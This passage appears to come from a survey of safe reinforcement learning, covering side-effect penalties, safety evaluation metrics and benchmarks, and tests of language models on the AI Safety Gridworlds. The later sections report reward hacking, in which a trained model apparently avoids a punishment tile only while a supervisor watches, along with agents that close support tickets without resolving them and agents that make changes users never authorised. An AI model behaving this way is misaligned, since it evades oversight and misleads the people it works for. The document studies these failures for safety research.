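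Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This would be easy on the simplified box grid, where any weight between 3.43 and about 858 makes the agent take the detour if standing still for a whole episode scores −100. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be much narrower elsewhere, so a single reduction in the weight might turn an idle agent into a harmful one.

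There may also be no useful range of λ. In a chaotic world, every small action changes a great deal compared with the baseline. Suppose each ordinary move on the box grid, including the sideways push, adds 0.4 to the side-effect penalty, and cornering the box adds 0.75. The total before scaling by λ is then 4 × 0.4 + 0.75 = 2.35 for the five-step unsafe route and 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 for the seven-step detour, so a larger λ makes the unsafe route more attractive. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories may help, because ordinary noise then cancels. SafeLife's side-effect score does something similar by averaging each board over 1,000 further steps.

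The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller would release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. The designer can choose auxiliary goals that treat the two differently, but must then anticipate which substances matter, even though the penalty was meant to make that unnecessary.

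### Newer work on the weight and on permissions

Recent work has mostly extended these ideas and done little to retest the original results. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep AUP's form but replace the value estimates with scores from any set of overseers, such as small language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a chosen cautious action. The penalty's weight changes during use almost as a multiplier does, with step size η, but the update uses an observed loss and a target instead of a cost and a budget.

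Overman and Bayati assume that the cautious action causes no loss. They prove that if λ starts at zero, the average loss over T steps exceeds the target by at most (λ̄/η + 1)/T, where λ̄ is a weight large enough to force the cautious action everywhere.

They tested this on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with labels for ethical violations. In one game, the unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and a reward of 54. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward 39.5, not much better than the 35 earned by always choosing the safest action. The method also stayed close to its targets in a test with coding agents. The guarantee is loose over such short runs. With their η of 0.1 and 100 steps, it would allow a violation rate 11 percentage points above the target even if λ̄ were only 1.

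The method avoids having to guess λ, but it must observe a loss after each action, so somebody must again define the harm. The weight adjusts only to the harms that were listed, even though the overseers may object to others.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't observe the whole state. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of several auxiliary goals, given what the agent believes before and after acting. This penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, and above the task. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step off-switch game is to wait for human approval. But the one-step definition treats doing nothing as leaving the world unchanged, so in a world that changes on its own it would have the same problem with the sushi as the starting-state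 baseline.

Another approach is to list what the agent may change, which is often much shorter than a list of what it must not change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for language-model agents in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task specifies the changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as damage. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that met their goal made an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before changing anything. Excluding those tasks, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%. This approach needs no baseline or reachability estimate, but somebody has to write the permissions for each task, and a permitted change can still be harmful.

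The check also ignores actions that only read information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) introduces tasks where reading something can permanently prevent the agent from making a change it needs to make later. This is a loss of options in the sense of relative reachability.

Training agents to avoid such mistakes is harder than detecting them. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training on both good and bad tool calls worked no better than fine-tuning on the good ones alone. None of the trained versions learned to ask for clarification when a request named an ambiguous contact.

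## Measuring whether a trained policy is safe

To evaluate a trained policy, researchers usually freeze it, run it for many new episodes, and record the return and total cost C of each one. They then summarize these results with a few statistics, and their choice of statistics can affect which policy looks safest.

### The common measures

Here d is the budget, and every row except the last covers test episodes of a frozen policy.

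| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Return | average total reward | any harm that doesn't reduce the reward |
| Average cost | average of C | how the cost is spread over episodes |
| Hidden performance | average of R\* | whether a change came from the task or from safety |
| Violation rate | share of episodes with C > d | how far those episodes exceed the budget |
| Excess cost | average of max(0, C − d) | whether violations are many and small or few and large |
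| Worst 10% | average C of the costliest tenth of episodes | how bad the single worst episode was |
| Largest cost | highest C in any episode | how often it happens |
| Cumulative violation | average over training of max(0, average cost − d) / d | bad episodes at times when the average is within the budget |

Two policies can have the same average cost but spread it very differently, as on the hot tiles. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. So they also report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is 100 here.

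The violation rate has the opposite weakness, because an episode just over the budget counts as much as one far over it. Some smoother scores have nearly the same problem. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) study a survival score that averages e^(−λC), where C is the cost up to a random stopping time. With λ = 1, a cost of 10 gives about 0.00005 and a cost of 10,000 gives practically zero, so the score barely distinguishes them. They show that this score can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without limit, even in a problem with two states and two actions.

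"Violation rate" also means different things in different papers, so readers need to know the definition to interpret the number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the share of time steps with any cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses the share of training episodes that exceed the limit. *CSPO* uses the share of training epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. If an agent always takes the short route of the two-route grid and the limit is 0.01, its violation rate is about 0.4% by time steps, 2% by episodes, and 100% by epochs, provided each epoch's average cost is estimated accurately.

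Hidden performance, R\*, can reveal harms that the cost function omits, such as the box pushed into the corner. But R\* adds task performance and safety into one score, so a higher score may only mean that the agent got faster.

### Three policies on the two-route grid

The next table shows scores for three policies for the two-route grid, with a budget of 0.01 expected falls per episode. For the hidden performance row, we assume that each fall does 500 points of damage that the reward leaves out.

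| Measure | Always short | Half and half | Always long | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 44.04 | 42.52 | 41 | short |
| Average cost | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | long |
| Return, if the average cost is within the budget | over budget | 42.52 | 41 | half and half |
| Violation rate | 2% | 1% | 0% | long |
| Excess cost | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | 0 | long |
| Average cost of the worst 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | long |
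| Largest cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | long |
| Hidden performance | 34.04 | 37.52 | 41 | long |
| Return minus 100 per fall | 42.04 | 41.52 | 41 | short |
| Return minus 200 per fall | 40.04 | 40.52 | 41 | long |

Each policy ranks first on at least one row. The half-and-half policy ranks first only on the third, which matches the constrained problem as the designer stated it. It meets the average budget exactly but has a violation rate of 1%, because a single fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01. The violation rate and excess cost apply the budget to each episode, so they can be positive even when a policy's average cost is within the budget.

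The worst-10% measure is stricter still. On this grid it equals ten times the risk of falling, so a designer who applied the same budget of 0.01 to it would be limiting the risk to 0.1%. The largest cost can't distinguish the short route from the half-and-half policy, and it depends on the length of the test. In a test of 50 episodes, the half-and-half policy has about a 60% chance of never falling, in which case its largest cost would be 0.

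### Why return and cost belong in separate columns

The last two rows combine return and cost into a single score, and the ranking reverses when the penalty changes from 100 to 200. With a penalty of 100, an agent that switches from the long route to the short one raises its score by 1.04 points, but its falls increase from none to two per hundred episodes. A training curve of the score alone would make this look like steady progress. A penalised score rises whenever the gain in return is larger than the penalty times the increase in cost.

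A learned multiplier makes the combined score even harder to interpret, because the penalty changes during training. If λ drops from 150 to 100, the penalised return of an agent on the short route rises from 41.04 to 42.04, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Ray and colleagues argue more broadly against judging safety by any statistic of a single fixed reward, including its variance and its worst values, because all of these mix the task with the safety requirement. Reporting return and fall rate in separate columns also lets readers decide how heavily to weigh harm. A reader who would subtract 1,000 points per fall can calculate a new score from the two columns, but can't recover either number from a score that already includes a 100-point penalty.

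Cost alone is also an inadequate measure of a policy. An agent that stands still on the two-route grid for all 100 steps has a return of −100 and a cost of zero. It ties with the agent that walks the long route to the goal in every table row that measures only harm.

Kwon and colleagues tested three methods on a dark grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. One of them, CDT, had the lowest violation rate, 11% compared with 18% and 23% for the other two. But it never learned to find the goal, and its final return was 0.01, compared with 0.83 and 0.89 for the others.

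*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, addresses this problem with a measure called coverage. Many of its safety rules apply only after the robot does something, such as picking up an object, so a robot that stalls early triggers few rules and breaks few of them. Coverage measures how much of the task the safety scores are based on. When it is low, a good score may only mean that the robot had few chances to break the rules. On the two-route grid, the share of episodes that reach the goal serves the same purpose.

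### How many test episodes are enough

Rare harms need long tests. Suppose a designer wants to tell a policy with a 1% risk of falling from one with a 2% risk. A standard formula gives the number of episodes needed for each policy:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between two equally risky policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. Distinguishing risks of 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 23,500 episodes per policy.

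Checking one policy against a known limit takes somewhat less data. With 1,600 episodes, a designer could accept a policy if it falls at most 22 times and reject it otherwise. This rule wrongly rejects a policy with a 1% fall rate about 6% of the time and wrongly accepts one with a 2% fall rate about 4% of the time.

Tests of 100 episodes are common but far too short for this purpose. If both policies run for 100 episodes, the riskier one has no more falls than the safer one in about 39% of comparisons. A test without falls is also weak evidence, since a policy with a 2% risk of falling per episode completes 100 episodes without a fall 13% of the time. If a policy has no violations in n episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its risk is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a violation.

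On a grid or in a fast simulator, running a few thousand episodes takes little time, so there is rarely a good reason to stop at 100. Estimating costs that build up over many steps, such as time spent over a speed limit, usually takes fewer episodes because every episode provides some information.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most published comparisons use a family of simulated robots that began with Safety Gym. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (21 November 2019), presents the suite as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints while they train. The suite has 18 benchmark environments and 9 more for debugging, each with a reward and separate cost signals. The layout changes at random in every episode.

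Ray and colleagues recommended three measures for evaluating a trained policy: the final policy's return, whether the final policy meets the constraints, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. The cost rate includes every cost the agent incurred during training, so good behavior in separate test runs doesn't improve it.

Unlike the cumulative violation in the first table, the cost rate allows low-cost periods to offset high-cost ones. For example, the agent that alternates between the short and long routes as its multiplier crosses 152 has an average cost of 0.01, exactly on budget. But half of its updates exceed the budget by 0.01, so its cumulative violation is 0.5, or half the budget. The cost rate suits harms that add up, such as wear, while the cumulative violation shows how far the policy exceeded its limit during training.

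Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University extended the original suite in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor that most researchers now use. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals, push objects or circle an area among hazards, and in its velocity tasks, running robots must obey a speed limit. Episodes in the tasks Tetteh and Fleming used last up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25. In a velocity task, each step over the limit counts 1 against the budget, so the robot can speed for 2.5% of a full episode.

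Tetteh and Fleming measured how cost is distributed on three of the navigation tasks, using five standard algorithms and 100 fresh episodes per trained policy. In the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report, the worst 10% of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO on the easiest task was within budget on average, although the paper's title suggests that all nine were. CPO's average cost on that task was 19, and its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

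The results suggest that average cost is a poor guide to the worst episodes. On the easiest task, the multiplier version of TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian had similar average costs, 47 and 55, but their worst-10% costs were 110 and 229. The exact ratios are uncertain because each method had only three or four training runs and each worst-10% estimate rests on ten episodes.

The tail can be hard to control even when it can be measured. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint in navigation with dense hazards, and return collapsed before the tail came within the budget. On two running robots, several methods brought the tail within the budget and kept a good return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control is possible when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive, which the running robots could do and the navigating ones mostly couldn't.

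### CRAX

Small samples are a persistent problem because simulated robots take so long to train. CRAX, released in June 2026, runs its physics and training on a graphics processor (GPU). Tomilin and colleagues report that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one GPU, and estimate that an equivalent run on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

The benchmark has eight tasks. In three, a robot reaches goals, pushes a block or circles a point while avoiding hazards or a boundary. In four, a walking robot has to obey a speed limit, stay under a low ceiling, avoid stepping on hazards, or keep certain feet off the ground. The last is reaching with a two-jointed arm. Each task has three difficulty levels. For instance, the six-legged robot must keep two feet off the ground at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3.

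Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and tested the final policies over 128 episodes. They count a method as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins the task. Among the methods tested, FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy and bounds the expected cost, while CRPO takes a step to increase reward when the cost is within the budget and a step to reduce cost otherwise. The last column of the table comes from the full list of results.

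| Method | Safe share of 24 task levels | Wins | Highest average cost on any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 12% | 2 | 1,245 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 | 50% | 1 | 418 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 | 25.3 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 | 26.5 |
| PPO with Sauté's remaining budget | 25% | 1 | 481 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 36.3 |

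PPO-Lagrangian has the best safety record, but its reward is often low. On the hardest goal task its reward was 7, while P3O's was 56 with a cost of 23.5. P3O has the most wins but only the fourth-best safe share, so which method looks best depends on the column used to rank them.

The safe share also exaggerates some differences. P3O's seven failures had average costs between 25.2 and 29.0, while the fixed penalty's twelve ranged from 34 to 418. If the cut-off were 27 instead of 25, P3O's safe share would rise from 71% to 88% and the PID version's from 79% to 100%, but the fixed penalty's would stay at 50%. A cost of 25.2 may well be a real breach of a firm limit, but it is far smaller than 418, and both count equally as failures.

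Policies that barely move also inflate a method's share of safe results. On the hardest level of the six-legged task, five methods were safe, but none earned a reward above 0.1, while PPO trained on reward alone earned about 16. P3O's reward of 0.1 there counts as one of its eight wins. FOCOPS was safe on all three levels of that task with rewards of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0, so part of its 83% comes from robots that had hardly learned to walk. The cost budget of 25 didn't always restrict behaviour, either. PPO ignores cost but still won on two levels, because its ordinary behaviour there happened to stay below the budget.

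### What happened during training

Final scores also leave out the harm done along the way. Tomilin and colleagues compared four of the methods on the level 1 tasks using

cumulative violation = 1 / (d × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt

where Ĉ(t) is the average episode cost after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by half the budget, averaged over training. The formula can't handle a budget of zero, since it divides by d.

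P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the most cumulative violation on every task where any of the four methods exceeded the budget, except circling. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its final cost was 19.3, but its average excess over the limit was larger than the budget itself. The PID multiplier had less violation than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either exceeded the budget. These differences could determine which method to choose for a robot that learns on the factory floor.

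Some studies report how soon a policy becomes safe, which is easy to misjudge when costs oscillate. On the two-route grid, the alternating agent returns to within the budget at every second update and exceeds it again at the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends counting a policy as having reached the threshold only when it stays there for several evaluations in a row.

### Seeds, intervals and tuning

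Testing one frozen policy for longer shows how safe that policy is, but a researcher has to repeat the training with new seeds to learn how safe the next policy from the same algorithm will be. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight level 1 tasks. They report the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the results, as a percentage of the average score.

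| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Adding seeds beyond the first five narrowed the interval only slowly. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still around 30% on the hardest, where training occasionally fails altogether. Those failures belong in the results, so researchers shouldn't discard their worst runs, which Leike and colleagues did in 2017.

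An interval can be narrow by chance. On the block-pushing and arm-reaching tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. A researcher who had only those three results could not have detected this.

Tuning can matter even more than seeds. In the main comparison, FOCOPS won the easiest block-pushing task with a reward of 64, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 27. Tomilin and colleagues then varied the general training settings, using three seeds and 300 million steps. These settings included PPO's clip, which limits how much an update benefits from moving the policy. Lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O from 25–34 to 81–82. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, scored 50 in the same runs.

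The setting is unrelated to safety, but changing it reversed the ranking. Three seeds are few for this task, but the jump is large and appears in all three methods. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, reaching 71 in a longer run with a different setting. The retuned costs were 24.9 for PPO-Lagrangian, 25.1 for the PID version and 25.9 for P3O, so only PPO-Lagrangian would have counted as safe. Many of the 24 wins probably depend on settings like this one. The safety results seem to depend less on them, because the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most settings.

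### How often and how far over the budget

In a November 2026 study of safe in-context learning by Kwon and colleagues, two methods ranked differently by violation rate than by excess cost. In safe in-context learning, a trained network adapts to a new task using its history of observations, rewards and costs, without changing its weights. Average cost isn't enough to judge safety because each deployment has its own budget, and a cost of 10 is within a budget of 15 but violates a budget of 5.

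Kwon and colleagues compared Safe AD, which imitates the recorded learning of another agent, with A-Lag, which adds a multiplier that adjusts after each episode. They used three seeds and 15 deployments per test task. The two measures are linked by an exact identity:

excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot of the violating episodes

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
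|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | 2.17 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | 2.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | 1.99 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, A-Lag exceeded the budget half as often but by twice as much, so the excess costs were nearly equal. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often but had the lower excess cost. Its average cost was slightly lower too, at 3.59 versus 3.70, but that difference is too small to be reliable with three seeds.

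On Ant, adding the multiplier to the same network lowered the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. Whether that is an improvement depends on the kind of harm. The violation rate matters most if any breach of the budget destroys the machine, but excess cost is the better guide for wear or heat, where damage grows with the size of the excess.

### Scores that count only safe episodes

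Another way to combine task and safety is to give credit only for safe work. Wagner and colleagues report the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no cost at all, and the safe reward, which is the average return after setting the return of every unsafe episode to zero. Their results for a simple robot driving to goals among many hazards, with a budget of zero and five seeds, include:

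| Method | Reward | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% | 1.6 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 34% | 2.2 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 15% | 0.95 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 88% | −2.2 |

CUP, which corrects each update to respect the predicted cost, has the highest ordinary reward, but most of it came from unsafe episodes. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, has the highest safety probability and the lowest reward. Neither ordinary reward nor safety probability is therefore enough on its own to choose a method. Safe reward isn't enough either, since FOCOPS scores best on it although two thirds of its episodes were unsafe. Wagner and colleagues therefore compare safe rewards only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, and safety probabilities only among methods with a positive safe reward. These cut-offs are reasonable, but they are a matter of judgement,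 and different cut-offs would change which methods come out best.

Replacing unsafe returns with zero raises the score for a violation when the return is negative. This is why CPO's safe reward is higher than its ordinary reward. On the two-route grid, the short route's safe reward is 44.1, slightly above its return of 44.04, because a fall counts as 0 instead of −3. An agent that would otherwise stand still and lose 100 points could improve its score by jumping into the lava. Shifting the returns first, so that zero is the worst outcome, prevents this.

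*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) evaluates a policy by its safe goal count, the number of training episodes that reach the goal without breaking any constraint, instead of adding up rewards. The count stays comparable when the map changes and the safe path gets longer, whereas the return would fall even if the agent behaved perfectly. But the count can never fall, even if the policy becomes unsafe late in training. The paper also tracks the rate at which the count grows, which falls when behaviour gets worse.

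### A reporting checklist

A report on a trained policy should let the reader check each of these points:

1. **The limit.** State the budget, what one unit of cost means, and whether the limit applies to the average, to each episode or to every step.
2. **Return and cost.** Give both separately and undiscounted, without penalties or shaping rewards. If a hidden score exists, add it as a third number.
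3. **Reference policies.** Include the same numbers for an agent that does nothing and for one trained on reward alone.
4. **Task completion.** Report how often the agent finishes the task, and how often it does so without a violation.
5. **Violations.** Give the violation rate with its definition, and the excess cost.
6. **Bad episodes.** Report the average cost of the worst 10% and the largest cost seen.
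7. **Test length.** Give the number of test episodes per policy. If there were no violations in n episodes, say that the risk could still be as high as about 3/n.
8. **Seeds.** Show the result of every training run, including failures, with a confidence interval. Use at least five seeds, and ten or more if runs disagree.
9. **Tuning.** List the settings tried for each method, and give every method a similar amount of tuning.
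10. **The tested policy.** Say how the checkpoint was chosen, and test it with the same randomness it will have in use.
11. **Training harm.** If the agent will learn on a real machine, report the total cost and the cumulative violation during training.

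## Whether findings on small grids hold for larger tasks and language models

A good evaluation shows how safe a policy is in the test environment, but most readers care about a different environment, such as a warehouse, a power network or an office where a language model has access to tools. Small tests are useful to these readers only if Leike and colleagues are right that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a harder environment.

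### Why failures are more informative than successes

The argument assumes that a generally safe algorithm should handle many cases, including the grid. Failing on the grid is therefore enough to show that an algorithm isn't generally safe, but it could pass and still be unsafe in other cases.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of candidate algorithms would be safe in the larger setting. Of these, 95% pass a grid test, but so do half of the unsafe ones. Passing then raises an algorithm's chance of being safe in the larger setting from 20% to 32%, while failing lowers it to about 2%.

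The result depends heavily on the 95% pass rate for safe algorithms. If the grid adds a difficulty, such as a map that is hard to read, perhaps only 60% of them pass. An algorithm that fails then still has a 17% chance of being safe elsewhere, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the test.

Researchers often make modest claims for small tests. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes its environments as "unit tests" for single abilities. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends simple environments for finding faults because researchers already know what good performance looks like in them. It expresses doubt that small simulations are as useful for ranking algorithms.

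*MDP Playground* (2019) is more optimistic, arguing that what makes a toy environment hard also makes a complex one hard because the algorithms it tested usually take no account of the particular environment. This describes DQN or PPO starting from random weights fairly well, but it describes a language model poorly, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about lava, water and boats.

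### Language models on the safety grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), the most direct test on language models, Çağatan and Zhao turned all nine AI Safety Gridworlds into text. At each step, the model receives the grid as rows of characters, along with its last four observations and moves, and replies with its reasoning and its next move. The prompt identifies the model as the letter A and lists the four possible moves, but doesn't mention the objective, the rewards or the hazards.

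Four models played 100 episodes on each grid, 20 for each of five seeds, with a limit of 50 steps instead of the original 100. The table gives average visible and hidden scores on four of the grids.

| Model | Absent supervisor | Boat race | Box | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 37.4 / 28.5 | −46.6 / −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 41.2 / 34.8 | −33.4 / −17.8 |
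| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 42.4 / 34.1 | −8.9 / 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 32.3 / 22.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

On the absent supervisor task, GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. Its visible score fits an agent that crosses the punishment tile every time, which would average at most 32. An agent that crosses only when the supervisor is absent would average 44. The gap between visible and hidden scores doesn't distinguish the two, since it is 15 for both. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that all four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. The models lost visible reward by ignoring the tile.

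In 50 steps of the boat race, laps and the back-and-forth loop each earn about 25 visible points, but only laps earn hidden points, up to 50. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to the perfect score for laps. GPT-5-mini sometimes got stuck in the loop. In one episode it moved between two tiles from step 36 onwards, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. But its average visible score of 9.43 is below its hidden score of 12.66, and an agent that consistently exploited the loop would have a higher visible score than hidden score. The other two models scored below zero on both, so they moved anticlockwise more than clockwise and collected few of the available rewards.

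The box grid is the clearest case of a 2017 failure recurring. The four models lost between 6.4 and 9.5 hidden points on average. Since the largest penalty is 10, each must have left the box in a bad place in well over half of its episodes.

On the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 41.27 of a possible 42 hidden points by walking straight down the corridor and accepting the interruptions. Its reasoning mistook the interruption tile, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. When the tile froze it, the model wrote that the item "must have been picked up". This pass predicts little, because a model that recognises an off-switch might behave quite differently.

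Some of the 2017 failures did not recur. In the island environment, where the earlier agents often drowned while learning, the language models averaged between 43.7 and 46 points, with too little variation for any of them to have drowned. They began with enough general knowledge to avoid the water.

In the lava world, average scores ranged from −6.5 to −54.7, although the best route earns about 40. One episode showed a new kind of failure. GPT-5-mini miscounted the columns, concluded that it was directly below a gap in the lava, and moved up into a lava tile. A model that receives coordinates or a camera image may not make this mistake, so the failure is weak evidence about other settings.

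The near-perfect scores on the whisky grid are suspicious. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9 points, more than the maximum of 44 for an agent that avoids the whisky, so it must usually have drunk it. That average implies only about seven steps per episode, which is hard to believe if 90% of the moves after drinking were random. The text version of the grid probably didn't apply the whisky's effect.

All four models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. Newer models probably read text maps better, but it is less clear that they would handle the box better, because a model needs more than ability to know whether the owner cares where the box ends up.

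### Ambiguity or reward hacking

The prompts don't state the objective, so the low hidden scores might reflect an unclear task. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. The model's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its visible score rose from −19.94 to 6.82. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had achieved a hidden score of 48.42 without being given a goal, so they conclude that the prompt is not the main problem.

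Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. Stating the goal closed just over half of the gap between the two models (31 of 57 hidden points). The rest seems to come from clumsy steering, since an agent exploiting the reward would have earned far more than 6.82 visible points. The test also covered only one model on one grid.

The objection is even stronger than this suggests, because the models had no training on the grids and no way to find out what the visible reward was, since the prompts never showed it. Calling their behaviour reward hacking is therefore a stretch. The results do show how the models behave by default when instructions leave out a hazard, as users' instructions often do.

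### Training language models on the visible reward

The objection is much weaker against Çağatan and Zhao's second set of experiments, which trained models directly on the visible reward. These experiments used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four grids. The training method, GRPO, samples several attempts (four in these experiments) from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training did not use the hidden score.

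The next table compares scores before and after training for the two larger models. The figures after training are approximate.

| Grid | Model | Before: visible / hidden | After: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 7B | −50 / −56 | 25 / 10 |
| Absent supervisor | 14B | −62.5 / −62.5 | 40 / 25 |
| Boat race | 7B | −24 / −23 | 22 / 0 |
| Boat race | 14B | −35 / −29 | 22 / 0 |

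The 7B runs used three seeds on each grid. One seed stalled on the absent supervisor grid, and the table gives the result for the other two. The 14B runs on these two grids stopped before they had fully converged.

Training opened a gap between visible and hidden scores of about 15 points in the absent supervisor task and 22 in the boat race. The hidden scores also rose, because the untrained models could barely get around the grids, but the visible scores rose much more. Çağatan and Zhao's summary that training fails to improve hidden performance is therefore too strong for these runs.

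The two models seem to have learned to respond differently to the supervisor. The 14B model's 40 visible points are more than an agent that always crosses the tile would score, so it must usually have avoided the tile when watched. Its gap of 15 means that it crossed in nearly every unwatched episode. A2C and Rainbow learned the same behaviour in 2017. The 7B model's 25 points are consistent with crossing every time. If this reading is right, the larger model, which also had the higher hidden score, was better at exploiting the flaw in the reward.

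Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. In their view, the models find a rewarding shortcut early and never try the safe route. They tested several remedies on some or all of the grids:

- step-by-step credit for individual moves,
- prompts that encourage exploration,
- a memory of ten steps instead of two,
- a bonus for more varied output.

None of these solved the problem, and a larger bonus for variety made the output incoherent.

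Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if a model had tried every route, the visible reward would not favor laps in the boat race or the safe route when the supervisor is absent. None of the remedies changed the reward or added a cost.

Poor exploration better explains the island results. The models up to 7B learned to head for the water, apparently because they did not distinguish it from the goal. Reaching either one ends the episode, and drowning early avoids further step penalties, as it did for the untrained agents described earlier. One 14B run found the goal and scored about 45, but the other runs of that size did not do so reliably. Models of all four sizes learned the lava world.

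### Learning rules from one-bit warnings

Gallego's April 2026 study supplies some of the missing information. After each dangerous step, the model receives a single warning bit, with no explanation. In each round, it plays three episodes, reads a record of its moves, rewards and warnings, and writes a short list of rules for the next round. There are three rounds, and the model's weights never change. The prompt explains how the grid works but not which actions are dangerous.

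Gallego ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five of the grids with three seeds. In the last round, both models had a median of zero warnings on every grid. On the box grid, Claude's median hidden score was 43 with warnings and 35 with only the reward. Claude had inferred that pushing the box from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe.

The absent supervisor environment was harder. Gallego's text reports a hidden score of 41 for both models, but the results table shows this only for Gemini. Claude's median was 25, and its scores ranged from 17 to 41 across seeds.

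Reflection without warnings could worsen results. In the boat race, Claude began by sailing clockwise, which earned 10 visible and 20 hidden points in 20 steps. After two rounds of reflecting on reward alone, it earned −5 visible and −10 hidden points. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the model lost visible reward too, so it had just adopted a worse plan.

False alarms did moderate damage on average. When half of the harmless steps also triggered a warning, Claude's hidden score fell by 15% across the five grids, but by 59% on the absent supervisor grid. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which may well be more harmful because the model can't learn to avoid a danger it is never warned about.

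The study also includes a small test of whether grid results carry over. Gallego wrote a matching text task for each grid. The boat race became a support desk where the agent can resolve tickets or just close them. Without feedback, both models sailed correctly on the grid but closed every ticket at the support desk. This earned 30 visible points and −10 hidden ones, while resolving the tickets would have earned 10 of each. The models probably behaved differently because closing a ticket earns three times as much visible reward as resolving it, while sailing the wrong way loses reward. A researcher who saw only the grid results would have had no warning of the support-desk behaviour.

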